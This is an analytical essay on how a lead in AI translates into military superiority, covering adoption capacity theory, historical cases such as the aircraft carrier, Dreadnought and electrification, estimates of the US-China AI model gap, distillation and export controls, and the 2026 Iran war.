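# Military superiority through AI: how it depends on the leading developer's strategy, and what it does to the risk of war

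## What military superiority means and what a forerunner can choose

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search drone video for targets, plan operations and steer uncrewed vehicles. The United States and China lead in developing the technology, and both governments expect it to strengthen their forces. A *forerunner* is a state that leads in developing AI, whether through its own laboratories or its companies. How much military strength a forerunner gains, and for how long, depends on what it does with its lead and on how other states respond.

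*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) compares AI with electricity and the internal combustion engine rather than with a missile or a tank. AI is a general-purpose technology, which means it keeps improving, has many uses and changes the technologies around it. A lead in AI is therefore not itself a weapon, and a country with that lead could still lose a war.

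### Better models, stronger forces and getting one's way

Discussions of winning an AI race tend to conflate leading in AI models, having more military power, and getting one's way in a dispute. A state leads in AI models when its laboratories or companies build the most capable general systems of the day, called frontier models. *Military power* is the ability of armed forces to achieve objectives against a resisting opponent. Getting one's way is a political result, such as the other side signing a treaty, leaving a territory or reopening a strait.

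Military power depends on more than good AI models. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016), the military analyst Stephen Biddle sorted theories of victory into those that credit numbers, better technology, or "force employment", the doctrine and tactics by which an army uses what it has. In *Military Power* (2010, first published in 2004), Biddle argued that force employment is central to modern war and has grown more important since 1900. If he is right, a lead in AI models improves only one of the things that decide battles.

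Horowitz gives two historical examples. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but because it led the world in battleships, it wanted carriers mainly to launch spotter planes for them. The Japanese and American navies treated the carrier as a mobile airfield and changed naval war. In 1940 Britain, France and Germany all had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft, but Germany had worked out a way of fighting that combined them. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), former US Secretary of the Navy Richard Danzig likewise argues that what matters most with AI is whether a military can absorb it.

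The gap between military power and getting one's way is just as wide, as the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 shows. American forces used the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled command and intelligence platform that runs on Palantir software. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. The American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that AI tools cut targeting work from hours or days to seconds (CNA, *Iran is ending the dream of remote-controlled war*). By late April, Iran had lost 130 of its fleet's 145 vessels and about 60 per cent of its 470 missile launchers, according to The National's *Why US military might and Israeli 'magical thinking' have battered, but not broken, Iran* (2026).

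Iran nonetheless closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes, and kept firing missiles and drones. In July, Shuker and Milburn (2026) judged in *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed* that Iran was dictating the terms of the peace. That may be too strong, since Iran's conventional losses were severe and other analysts warn against mistaking the regime's survival for victory. But in late November, O'Connor still found no conclusive outcome. Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told him that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory.

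The war is weaker evidence about AI than it looks. Iran was never a rival in frontier models, so its resistance doesn't show how a contest between two advanced AI powers would go. The strike counts also don't isolate what AI added, because two very strong air forces would have hit many targets without it.

### One weapon, one rival, every rival

An edge in one weapon is the smallest kind of advantage. A state might have quieter submarines than its rival, or software that finds missile launchers faster, and still lose a war if the rival is stronger in everything else.

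*Military superiority* is a larger claim. It means having enough advantage over a given rival to win most fights with it with acceptable losses. A state may be superior to one neighbour and inferior to another, or superior only near its own coast. A state that can win every battle, but only with losses its public won't accept, is not superior in this sense. The United States plainly had superiority over Iran's navy in a fight between ships, but that didn't guarantee it could keep tankers safe from mines, speedboats and drones.

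Dominating all rivals at once takes a still larger advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the extreme case, an advantage big enough to let its holder dominate the world, a "decisive strategic advantage". People arguing about AI often go from a plausible claim about an edge to a conclusion about dominance, but each step in between needs its own support.

Superiority is *sustained* when it outlasts the rival's attempts to copy or counter it. A three-year lead is long if the rival needs ten years to catch up, but it makes no difference if the rival finds a cheap counter in six months. A rival copies a capability by fielding the same thing and counters it by making it matter less, which can take far less technology. Iran, for example, had buried its missile assembly deep underground and let junior officers decide when to fire, so that killing their superiors did not stop the launches.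 Neither measure required a frontier AI model. Copying can be much harder, as with stealth aircraft. Horowitz calls stealth uniquely difficult to copy by the standards of the past few hundred years.

A state without superiority can still protect itself through *deterrence*, which means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it would gain. It can make the attack likely to fail (denial) or threaten to hurt the attacker afterwards (punishment). Suppose a disputed province is worth 10 to the stronger state, which sees an even chance that the weaker one will retaliate and do damage worth 40. The expected loss is 20, so the stronger state does not attack, although it would win the battle for the province. Superiority is therefore much less useful against an opponent who can still punish.

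### Narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence

The advantage a state might gain from an AI lead also depends on what kind of AI it has. *Narrow AI* does one specific task. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go, can only play Go, and software that recognises vehicles in drone footage is also narrow. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people. *Superintelligence* is AI that greatly exceeds the best human experts in nearly every intellectual field.

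Horowitz placed AI on a scale from narrow systems to superintelligence and wrote almost entirely about the narrow end, where the working systems were in 2018. Frontier models have since become more general. A single model can now hold a conversation, write software and solve some advanced mathematics problems, and Pruet and colleagues observe that more general systems are replacing specialised functions. They also describe "spiky" AI, which has extraordinary abilities in a few areas, such as breaking into or defending computer networks, but not in others. A forerunner could therefore gain a real military edge well before anyone agrees that it has AGI.

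### Four choices

A forerunner's *development strategy* is its set of choices about what to research, which military applications to build, how fast to go and how much to share.

The main choice in research is between general models and specialised military systems. General models may change warfare more in the long run, and a commercial market funds much of the work, but rivals have commercial markets too. Horowitz expects AI that grows out of civilian products to spread quickly, and systems that come only from defence research to be harder to imitate. His example of the second kind is software that coordinates a whole military operation at machine speed, which has no obvious civilian equivalent. Specialising is also risky. Pruet and colleagues point out that a state that invests in the wrong kind of AI ends up weaker than a rival that invested more wisely, perhaps in something other than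 AI.

The choice of applications determines which parts of the armed forces AI affects. Software that sorts drone video threatens nobody's career, and Horowitz counts Project Maven, the American programme that built such software, among the easier things for a military to adopt. Swarms of cheap drones that take over work from fighter pilots, by contrast, threaten the people who run air forces. A RAND Corporation report by Burdette and colleagues (2026), *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, advises the US military to use AI for purposes rather different from faster targeting: mass, deception, resilience against cyberattack and "mission command", the practice of leaving decisions to lower ranks.

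A forerunner can choose how quickly to field military AI, but moving faster leaves less time to make sure it works. Enemies will try to hack and fool any military AI, and operators won't rely on a system that performs worse than the equipment they already have. Moving fast also affects what rivals believe about the forerunner's intentions.

The last choice is between secrecy and openness. Google released its machine-learning software TensorFlow to the public in 2015, and some researchers publish their methods because they think shared knowledge makes AI safer. Rivals benefit from this work too. Secrecy slows them down, but Horowitz expects states that cannot measure a competitor's progress to assume the worst.

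A government makes only some of these choices itself. Companies set much of the research agenda and often decide what to publish. Pruet and colleagues cite an estimate that private investment in AI in the United States exceeded $100 billion in 2024, while the Defense Department's entire budget for research, development and testing was about $140 billion in 2025. A government can buy, regulate, subsidise or forbid what companies develop, but a good part of its strategy still consists of their business decisions.

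### States A and B

An example with invented states and numbers illustrates the effect of these choices. State A is the forerunner, and state B is its closest rival. A's best model is 12 months ahead of B's. A's forces are large and slow to change, and they need 24 months to turn a new model into something units can fight with, while B's forces need 18. A's new model appears in month 0.

If A keeps its model to itself, B builds an equivalent in month 12 and fields it in month 30. A fields its own version in month 24. A's military edge is its lead in models plus B's adoption time minus A's adoption time: 12 + 18 − 24 = 6 months. A loses half of its 12-month lead because it takes six months longer than B to adopt the model. The table shows the effect of changing one choice at a time.

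| A's choice | A fields the capability | B catches up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the model secret | Month 24 | Month 30, by copying | A is ahead for 6 months |
| Publish the model | Month 24 | Month 18, by adopting A's model | B is ahead for 6 months |
| Keep it secret and rush it into service | Month 12 | Month 30, by copying | A is ahead for 18 months, if the system works |
| Keep it secret but build a targeting tool that B can blunt | Month 24 | Month 27, by hiding and scattering its launchers | A is ahead for 3 months |
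| Run a separate, secret military research programme | Month 36 | Month 72, by copying from scratch | A is ahead for 36 months |

A's lead in models is 12 months in every row, but its military position ranges from six months behind B to three years ahead. The three-year advantage in the bottom row assumes that B cannot begin until it sees A's system at work in month 36. If B learned about the system earlier through espionage, A's lead would be considerably shorter. A would also have risked three years and a great deal of money on a single project.

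Each row measures an advantage in only one capability. Whether that advantage makes A militarily superior to B depends on the rest of both forces. Even then, whether A gets its way depends on how B can still punish an attack.

### Can the lead last, and does it make war more likely?

Vladimir Putin made the most famous claim that A's lead can last when he told Russian students in September 2017, "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (Meyer, 2017) reports that he also called a monopoly "strongly undesirable" and promised that Russia would share its know-how if it led, although people usually quote his prediction as a boast or a threat.

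Pruet and colleagues summarize the essays *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* as exploring how rapid progress could turn even a small lead into a decisive one. Horowitz thinks one country is unlikely to get so far ahead in AGI that it could secure its position before others caught up. Those who regard AI as a "normal technology" expect its capabilities to improve gently as states spend more on it. If they are right, A's military gains would be modest and gradual.

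The risk of war depends partly on the nature of A's lead. A's superiority might keep the peace by persuading B that an attack would fail. Pruet and colleagues argue that B has little motive to attack A's AI programme if A's gains come gradually, but has a stronger reason to strike while it still can if it expects a sudden and decisive gain. Horowitz is more pessimistic about the ordinary case and expects states to fear one another's progress and hurry to match it whether military AI spreads slowly or fast.

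## First-mover advantage and how fast rivals catch up

A *first-mover advantage* is what a state gains by fielding a capability before others do. The advantage shrinks through *diffusion*, the spread of a technology or a way of fighting to other states. Britain built a revolutionary battleship in 1906 and Germany soon had one like it, whereas the American advantage in stealth aircraft lasted for a generation. How long a lead in AI would last depends partly on which of these cases it resembles.

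### Why some innovations spread faster than others

The international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz suggested that states copy one another's military technology quickly. Later research found that the speed varies a good deal, and in 2010 Horowitz proposed *adoption capacity theory* to explain why. Adoption capacity is the money and organisational flexibility a military needs to use an innovation. The more of either an innovation requires, the more slowly it spreads.

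The money needed to adopt a military technology depends first on unit cost, especially for hardware, and also on whether the technology has a commercial market. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, which applies the theory to AI, Horowitz gives the example of nineteenth-century railways. They let armies gather and move faster than ever, but merchants wanted them too, so companies built dense networks around the world and no country kept much of an edge. Stealth has no civilian customers, costs a great deal and is very complex, so few states can copy it.

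An innovation is organisationally disruptive if it changes what a military considers its main job or threatens the status of the people who run it. The US armed forces declined to fund the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier by itself. The Navy instead bought a drone that refuels crewed jets. Horowitz sees this as bureaucratic resistance to a machine that might have displaced pilots.

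An expensive innovation that fits existing habits tends to keep the strongest state on top, because high cost favours states that are already rich and strong. An innovation that upsets those habits often favours challengers and can change how states rank, because officers in the leading force find it hard to argue for change when they believe they are winning.

A weapon's effect can also change once rivals have it. Machine guns helped the attacker when only one side had them, but once both sides had them, along with barbed wire, they helped produce the trench stalemate of the First World War.

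The theory is easier to apply to financial costs than to organisations. Anyone can look up the price of a ship, but Horowitz concedes that it is hard to tell whether a military is open to a technology until it has tried to adopt it. It would be circular to call a military inflexible because it failed to adopt a technology, and then to explain the failure by its inflexibility.

### The aircraft carrier and HMS Dreadnought

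The carrier was expensive for every navy, but it disrupted some navies more than others. Admirals who had spent their careers in battleships dominated many fleets, and the Royal Navy had the most to unlearn. Japan and the United States were rising naval powers with less invested in the old way of fighting. Britain invented the carrier but gained little from it, as the theory predicts.

Carriers remained hard to copy even after everyone understood how to use them. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed. By 2018 the Chinese navy had worked on carrier operations for two decades and, in Horowitz's judgement, was only starting to become competent. A crew has to launch and recover aircraft while the ship works with the rest of the fleet, and a navy can't get that skill just by buying a carrier.

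HMS Dreadnought, the British battleship of 1906, carried a uniform battery of big guns where earlier battleships had mixed large and medium ones. It was very expensive and had no civilian use, but it fitted the navy's existing organisation because it was a better version of a ship the navy already used. The theory implies that such a ship should spread quickly among the few states rich enough to build it. Germany did copy it quickly, so the design gave Britain only a short advantage. Britain stayed ahead in the long run because its shipyards built more of them.

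Secrecy would not have helped Britain much either. Japan and the United States had thought of an all-big-gun ship before Britain did, according to the naval historian Robert Farley, quoted in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019).

Both cases fit adoption capacity theory. The carrier is one of Horowitz's own illustrations, though, so it isn't much of an independent test.

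### Why a stealth fighter is harder to copy than a battleship

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2018), Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue that copying weapons was far easier in the Dreadnought's time than it is now. Weapons have become so complex, they say, that imitation no longer saves much time or money. Many scholars had assumed that rising states enjoy an "advantage of backwardness" because they can let the leader pay for the research and then imitate it cheaply. The Gillis compare Germany's battleships with China's effort to match American stealth fighters. China struggled even though it had help from foreign investment, trade and cyber-espionage on a scale Germany never had.

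One obstacle is that much of the knowledge is tacit, held by skilled people but never written down. Andrea Gilli told Gady (2019), in *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can’t Steal Its Way*, that this knowledge is now spread across so many people that stealing blueprints, or even kidnapping an engineer, won't supply it. Tiny errors can also be fatal, such as making the cooling holes in a jet engine slightly too wide or too narrow. China had worked on fighter engines since the 1980s and spent more than $20 billion on aircraft engines in a decade, but in 2019 its most advanced engine exploded in ground tests.

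Even a weapon's original maker can lose the knowledge needed to produce it. In the 1990s the US Navy began refurbishing the nuclear warheads on its Trident missiles and found that it could no longer make a material code-named Fogbank. The people who knew how had retired or moved on without leaving records. Recovering the process took more than a decade and $69 million, according to the Gillis' *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* (The Washington Post, 2019). The Gillis still think stolen data can be valuable to a country that is "almost there" and has only one or two problems left to solve.

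In The Diplomat's *Is China’s Path to Military Parity With the US* (2019), Farley took the Gillis' argument to mean that first-mover advantages may be growing. But he thought the Dreadnought was easy to copy because it rearranged existing technologies. The Gillis replied that it was the most complex weapon of its day and used parts barely out of development. Farley's other objection, that many important weapons, such as cruise missiles, are much easier to master than stealth, is harder to answer (The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth*, 2019).

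A rival may not need to copy the leader's best weapon. Gady pointed out to the brothers that an American carrier costs over $13 billion and a long-range anti-ship missile about a million at most, so the price of one carrier would buy some 13,000 missiles. Mauro Gilli accepted that countermeasures are often cheaper than their targets but said that the leader can impose costs too. The American B-1 bomber, for example, forced the Soviet Union to spend heavily on air defences. The Gillis make a good case that copying the most advanced aircraft takes a long time, but this doesn't show that the aircraft will stay useful for that long.

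### Horowitz's two scenarios for AI

In Horowitz's first scenario, the AI that armies need is *dual-use*, close to what companies already sell to civilians. It spreads quickly, so leads are short. Horowitz compares this to the late nineteenth century, when France, Germany, Britain, Japan and the United States all competed in steel, chemicals and electricity. Armies end up with AI of about the same quality, so they compete by having more machines or using them better. Wealthy countries with small populations, such as Australia, can use machines to make up for having fewer soldiers. The military gap between the United States and China narrows, as does the gap between those two and other states.

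In the second scenario, the most important systems come from purely military research, or need computing that only the richest states and companies can afford. Rivals have to steal the technology or work it out from what they can observe. First movers keep their advantage for longer, and the gap between the great powers and everyone else widens. The ranking among the great powers could still change. Horowitz imagines a Chinese military that shifts power in the Asia-Pacific by developing battle-management software sooner than the United States, or by being more willing to use it.

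AI has since developed with features of both scenarios. Frontier models come from companies with civilian customers, as in the first, but training them takes enormous amounts of computing, as in the second. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Anthropic, a leading American AI company, spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The commercial market speeds up diffusion while the cost of computing slows it down, so the theory alone isn't enough to predict how long a lead will last. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe have responded to Horowitz with an argument about industrial strength.

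The cost of computing also gives the leader only partial protection from rivals. Horowitz observed that running a finished algorithm takes far less computing than training it. A rival that can't afford to train a model may still be able to run one it has copied.

### Stealth aircraft or software?

A trained model is a computer file, and an exact copy works as well as the original, whereas a thief who steals the drawings of a jet engine still has to cast the turbine blades. The obstacles the Gillis describe apply to building the next frontier model, which takes experienced people and a lot of trial and error, but they hardly apply to copying one that exists. Horowitz's example of the Reaper, an American armed drone, illustrates the same point, since a version that flew itself would look identical from outside and differ only in its software.

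Not all software is easy to reproduce, however. In War on the Rocks, the Gillis consider an error rate of 5.9 defects per thousand lines of code. At that rate, a fighter with a million lines would have 5,900 defects, and modern fighters have millions of lines. In The Diplomat, they listed aerospace software and engines among the fields in which China lagged in 2019.

Military AI has to work with particular radars, radios and missiles, and keep working while an enemy jams and hacks it. Someone who copies the model gets neither the integration with that equipment nor the resistance to attack. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, thinks American military predominance now comes from supremacy in AI models, but even he calls access to them only a necessary condition.

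The AI model should therefore spread like software, while the military system around it may be nearly as hard to reproduce as a stealth fighter. A forerunner's advantage should be short if it relies on having the better model, but could last longer if it has integrated AI deeply into its forces.

### How far China is behind

American companies have built every model at the frontier since 2023, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into a single index of capability. Other estimates of China's lag use different tests. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports the estimate from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and NDTV reports the one from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives Stanford University's figure,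 which measures the gap in scores rather than in time.

A related gap separates *closed* models, which companies keep on their own servers, from *open-weight* models, which anyone can download. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model.

| Reported by | Comparison | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models and the American frontier, on Epoch's index | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
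| The Decoder | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the leading American models, in CAISI's tests | 2026 | About 8 months |
| NDTV | Chinese open-weight models and closed frontier models, in AISI's tests of cyber tasks | 2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| The Next Web | Best American and Chinese models, in Stanford's AI Index | April 2026 | 2.7 per cent |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models, on Epoch's index | Since January 2026 | 4 months on average, or 8 index points |

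Elbaum traces the percentage gap between US and Chinese models to the Arena leaderboard, where people vote for the better of two answers, and puts it at 17 per cent in 2023. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 per cent in October. The smaller figure may overstate how far China has caught up, because two models can please voters almost equally on everyday questions while one is much better at hard problems.

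The figures in months have a different weakness. A lag of eight months means that China's best model matches the best American model of eight months ago, but it doesn't tell us when China will match today's best American model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) therefore distinguishes a backward-looking gap from a forward-looking one. The two can differ a lot if progress comes in jumps.

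Developers' own test results also need checking. The Chinese company Moonshot reported that its July 2026 open-weight model, Kimi K3, beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 tests but beat the stronger Claude Fable 5 on only 12. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on CAISI's private tests than DeepSeek's own report suggested.

Unreleased models make the gap more uncertain. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to Epoch's seven-month estimate because American companies often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. Carlos Perez, a security specialist, told The Cipher Brief that China has unreleased models too, so the real gap could be smaller or larger.

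Most of these estimates put the gap at between four and nine months. AISI found that it was shrinking, but *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that it might grow to as much as nine months.

### What widens and narrows the gap

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has tried to explain the size of the lag. According to ChinaTalk, IFP estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Past trends suggest that this would give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that China recovers about 6.5 of those months through distillation, which leaves a lead of about 6.5 months. That is close to the measured gap, but evidence on distillation is scarce, so the match may be partly luck.

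A 16-to-1 computing advantage is four doublings, so on a simple reading each doubling accounts for 3.25 months of the expected 13-month lead. If China doubled its computing while the United States added none, the ratio would halve to 8 to 1, but the expected lead would shrink by only a quarter, to 9.75 months.

**Chip export controls** are meant to keep that ratio high. The United States began banning exports of its most advanced AI chips to China in 2022, though Chinese companies still have access to American chips through smuggling and foreign cloud services. Anthropic calls the controls "incredibly successful" and says that Chinese laboratories stay close only through talent, loopholes in the controls and distillation. Anthropic competes with those laboratories, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee that the Chinese laboratories were short of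 computing power because of both export controls and a lack of capital. It is hard to say how much of the American lead would remain if the controls ended.

**Distillation** shortens the leader's advantage by giving a follower some of the benefit of the leader's computing without owning it. Toner (2026) described it to a US Senate committee as prompting one model for outputs that become training data for another. The follower's "student" model learns to produce answers similar to those of a stronger "teacher" model, and the follower never needs the teacher's weights. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges of this kind. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) objects that distillation is a widely accepted technique in the industry.

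American companies now hide their models' full reasoning and look for suspicious accounts. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, but it expects attackers to find ways round them. Resellers in China offer access through overseas proxies, and a developer who uses a model to write software still sees the code it writes and the steps it takes. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, adds that Chinese developers keep what they gain from each generation they distil, even if defences later improve.

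A leading developer can completely prevent distillation of a model by not releasing it, because rivals then have no outputs to copy. Elbaum proposes a milder version that would give the Pentagon exclusive use of a breakthrough model for a time before its public release. A longer delay would reduce the companies' sales, but the country might still keep its lead, since ChinaTalk expects Chinese laboratories to fall behind when they have no new American models to learn from.

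**Open release** gives rivals more than they could get through distillation, because they receive the working model itself. If A publishes its best weights, B and everyone else catch up in models that day. At present, mainly the follower does this. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* notes that most of China's leading AI companies let anyone download their best models. American laboratories can study these too, so China gives up some of its discoveries. The larger effect may be on third countries, which can now run a model about four months behind the frontier on their own machines. This is the levelling that Horowitz expected from dual-use AI.

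**Espionage** should be more useful against AI than against aircraft, because stolen weights are a finished product. Chinese laboratories are also "almost there" in the Gillis' sense, since they have the staff and at least some of the chips to run and adapt what they steal. But stolen weights give the thief only one model, which becomes outdated within months, and not the ability to train its successor. Stolen research methods might help for longer.

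### From a lead in models to a window in the field

Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that people in Washington had no clear answer when asked how far ahead of China would be far enough. For military purposes, the lead needed depends on how long each side takes to put a model into service.

A country that gets an AI model later than its rival can still field it first. Suppose country B gets a model equal to country A's six months after A does, but B needs 24 months to field it and A needs 36. B's forces then have it 30 months after A got its model, six months before A's forces do.

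If the fielding times are exchanged, A has the system in month 24 and B in month 6 + 36 = 42, giving A a window of 18 months. The lead in models is the same in both cases, but the gap between the two fielding dates has shifted by 24 months.

A bigger lead in models wouldn't give a slow military much of an advantage. Suppose A ended distillation entirely and its lead grew from six months to 13, roughly what IFP's estimate implies. With the original fielding times, A would field in month 36 and B in month 13 + 24 = 37, giving A a window of one month. With the six-month lead, A could get the same window by cutting its fielding time from 36 months to 29.

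The Cipher Brief goes too far when it argues that a lead of a few months is effectively meaningless in military terms because armed forces take years to absorb AI. If both sides take equally long, the side with a six-month lead still fields the technology six months earlier. Some uses also need much less preparation. A cyber unit might need only weeks to start using a model that finds software flaws, which would make six months a long lead.

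The 18-month window may also be shorter, because B can learn from watching A. In the mid-nineteenth century every country in Europe had railways, rifles and the telegraph, but Prussia was the first to combine them to move and concentrate its forces rapidly. Other armies then reorganised to do the same. If A uses its new system in a war, B will see what works and may not need the full 36 months.

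## Industrial and economic strength as the basis of a lasting lead

The military advantages worked out so far for state A last from a month to a few years, ending when state B fields the same system or finds a counter. A lead lasting decades would need a broader basis, which might be civilian industry or wealth. An army can draw on civilian engineers, factories and power stations to put a technology to use. If AI made A's economy grow faster than B's for long enough, A could also outspend B, even in fields where B had caught up.

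### What makes a technology general-purpose

Studies of military innovation mostly concern single weapons such as the aircraft carrier. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, point out that a review of 60 cases, which Horowitz co-wrote, does not mention electricity. They take from economic history the three marks of a general-purpose technology: it keeps improving, has many uses and changes the technologies around it. The screw doesn't qualify because, although nearly every industry uses it, its only use is to fasten things together. Most of the benefit of a general-purpose technology comes from the changes in surrounding technologies. Factories saved little energy by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, but their productivity rose when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor.

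A *dual-use* technology has both civilian and military applications. Every general-purpose technology is dual-use, but many dual-use technologies are too narrow to be general-purpose. Aircraft engines are a hard case because they kept improving and made new ways of fighting possible, such as strategic bombing. But they have few uses apart from moving aircraft, so Ding and Dafoe don't count them as general-purpose. They also offer a rough test based on everyday language. People talk about the electrification or computerisation of an army, and Chinese has the word *zhinenghua* for making one "intelligent", but no one has needed a similar word for aircraft engines. Ding and Dafoe admit that the boundary is fuzzy and that some scholars count aircraft as general-purpose.

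The distinction affects how much a military depends on the civilian economy. A state can keep a strong nuclear arsenal without a strong civilian nuclear industry. But most uses of electricity and AI are civilian, so most of the money, talent and new ideas are civilian too.

### How electricity changed armed forces

Ding and Dafoe expect a general-purpose technology to change military power broadly, after a long delay, and partly by making factories more productive. They test this against the history of electricity from the mid-1800s to the end of the First World War, using trade journals of the time, later histories and the writings of B. A. Fiske, an American admiral and inventor.

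Electricity did have many military uses. The French used searchlights when the Prussians besieged Paris in 1870, and New York's harbour forts had them by 1898. The telegraph helped Prussia mobilise quickly. By 1914, about half the ships in the British battle fleet could each fire their guns together from one central position on board. HMS Dreadnought owed much of its power to electrical rangefinders and communications, which let its big guns work as a single system at long range.

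Few people at the time guessed which uses would matter. Many expected electric rays that would destroy whole armies. Fiske, one of the best-informed observers, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". That same year Russian forces jammed the radios of Japanese battleships, in the first wartime use of electronic countermeasures.

The industrial effect is harder to measure. Electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power in American factories in 1899 and 55 per cent in 1919. Britain had 154 military aircraft in August 1914, and four years later its factories were building 30,000 a year. Ding and Dafoe credit cheap electricity with much of this increase. But governments at war were also spending enormous sums on aircraft, which would have raised output considerably even without electric motors. One study they cite casts doubt on whether electrification raised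 productivity at all, though newer work based on patents suggests that it did.

The evidence for delay is stronger. Practical dynamos, which generate electric current, became available to industry in the 1870s but did not have their full effect on American manufacturing until the 1920s. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and the British fleet carried radio sets in 1900, but Germany did not finish equipping its air force with them until 1938. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship.

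If AI keeps to the same timetable, counting from the breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its main military effects will arrive around the 2050s. Ding and Dafoe mention evidence that such delays have been getting shorter. AI might shorten its own delay further, because adopting it partly involves writing software, which AI can now do. But it would do little to overcome resistance from officers who feel threatened. The heavy use of AI against Iran in 2026 doesn't refute Ding and Dafoe's timetable, because armies were using searchlights half a century before electricity had its full effect.

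### Britain, Russia and the submarine

Ding and Dafoe argue that a general-purpose technology favours armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry in that technology, which they call the industrial dependency hypothesis. A navy can adopt one new weapon by training a small group of specialists, but to electrify its ships, forts and signals it needs electricians everywhere, and it has to compete with civilian companies for them. Fiske complained that the US Navy's best electrical men kept leaving for civilian jobs.

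Russia is the main example of an army without that support, though it was not technologically backward. Before the jamming of 1904, Russian electric mines had damaged two British ships in the Crimean War, and Japan had sent officers to study at Russia's mine school in 1877. The Russian military trained scientists, paid for research and bought more electricity than anyone else in the country.

None of this gave Russia an electrified army. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, German forces captured about 100,000 Russians after listening in on their marching orders, which the Russians lacked the equipment and skill to encrypt properly. One of the two main Russian armies there had 25 telephones. Russian industry imported its high-voltage transformers and measuring instruments, and could not make its own when the war cut off supplies. Britain, with a much larger electrical industry, broke German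 ciphers and tracked German radio traffic at sea. Russia's electricity production per head did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930, according to an international dataset on technology adoption.

Ding and Dafoe use submarines to test whether poverty or officers' resistance to anything new explains Russia's failure with electricity. Submarines came into service in the same period and disrupted naval warfare at least as much, but they had few civilian uses and needed only a narrow group of skilled people. If poverty or resistance to change were the cause, Russia should have failed with submarines too. But it had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, according to a dataset of naval strength, and naval historians rate the best of them as equal to foreign boats.

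This is a sensible check, but submarines are an imperfect comparison. They ran on electric batteries under water, and one of the Russian fleet's main weaknesses was that it relied on Germany for diesel-electric engines. The scale is also very different, since a country with few engineers can have enough for 18 submarines but not for an army of millions. Russia could therefore have done well with submarines and badly with electricity even if its electrical industry had been no weaker than the rest of its economy.

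Comparing Britain with Germany would have been a harder test. Ding and Dafoe say that their hypothesis holds even among developed states, but Russia in 1914 was much less developed than Britain. They concede that a single case supports only limited generalisation. The Russian case is good evidence that a few brilliant applications are not enough to transform an army, but weaker evidence that the electrical industry in particular, rather than general wealth and education, explains the difference between Britain and Russia.

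### Do laggards catch up?

Ding and Dafoe dispute one of Horowitz's scenarios, the dual-use scenario, in which military gaps narrow. They argue that laggards will not necessarily catch up just because civilian companies drive the technology forward.

Much of the dispute is over what counts as having the technology. Ding and Dafoe would judge how far electricity had reached an army by how many of its units used it and how well, not by whether the army had bought a dynamo. The adoption capacity a military needs depends on the application. Navies, for example, needed far more of it to adopt radio than to adopt searchlights. A strong industrial base helps with every application.

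China's short lag in AI models supports Horowitz's view. Ding and Dafoe describe a slower process, which begins once an army has the model and has to fit it to thousands of different jobs. They conclude that armed forces need a wide supply of ordinary AI engineers more than they need star researchers.

Their argument doesn't necessarily favour the forerunner, however. Russia was first to use jamming in war and gained little from it. If one country has the best AI laboratories but its rival has more engineers and better factories, slow adoption would work in the rival's favour. Since the United States and China both have large AI industries, the theory is more useful for predicting their lead over other countries than for predicting which of the two will come out ahead.

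### When a head start grows

A strong industrial base might keep A ahead of B, but the gap will keep widening only if A continues to grow faster than B.

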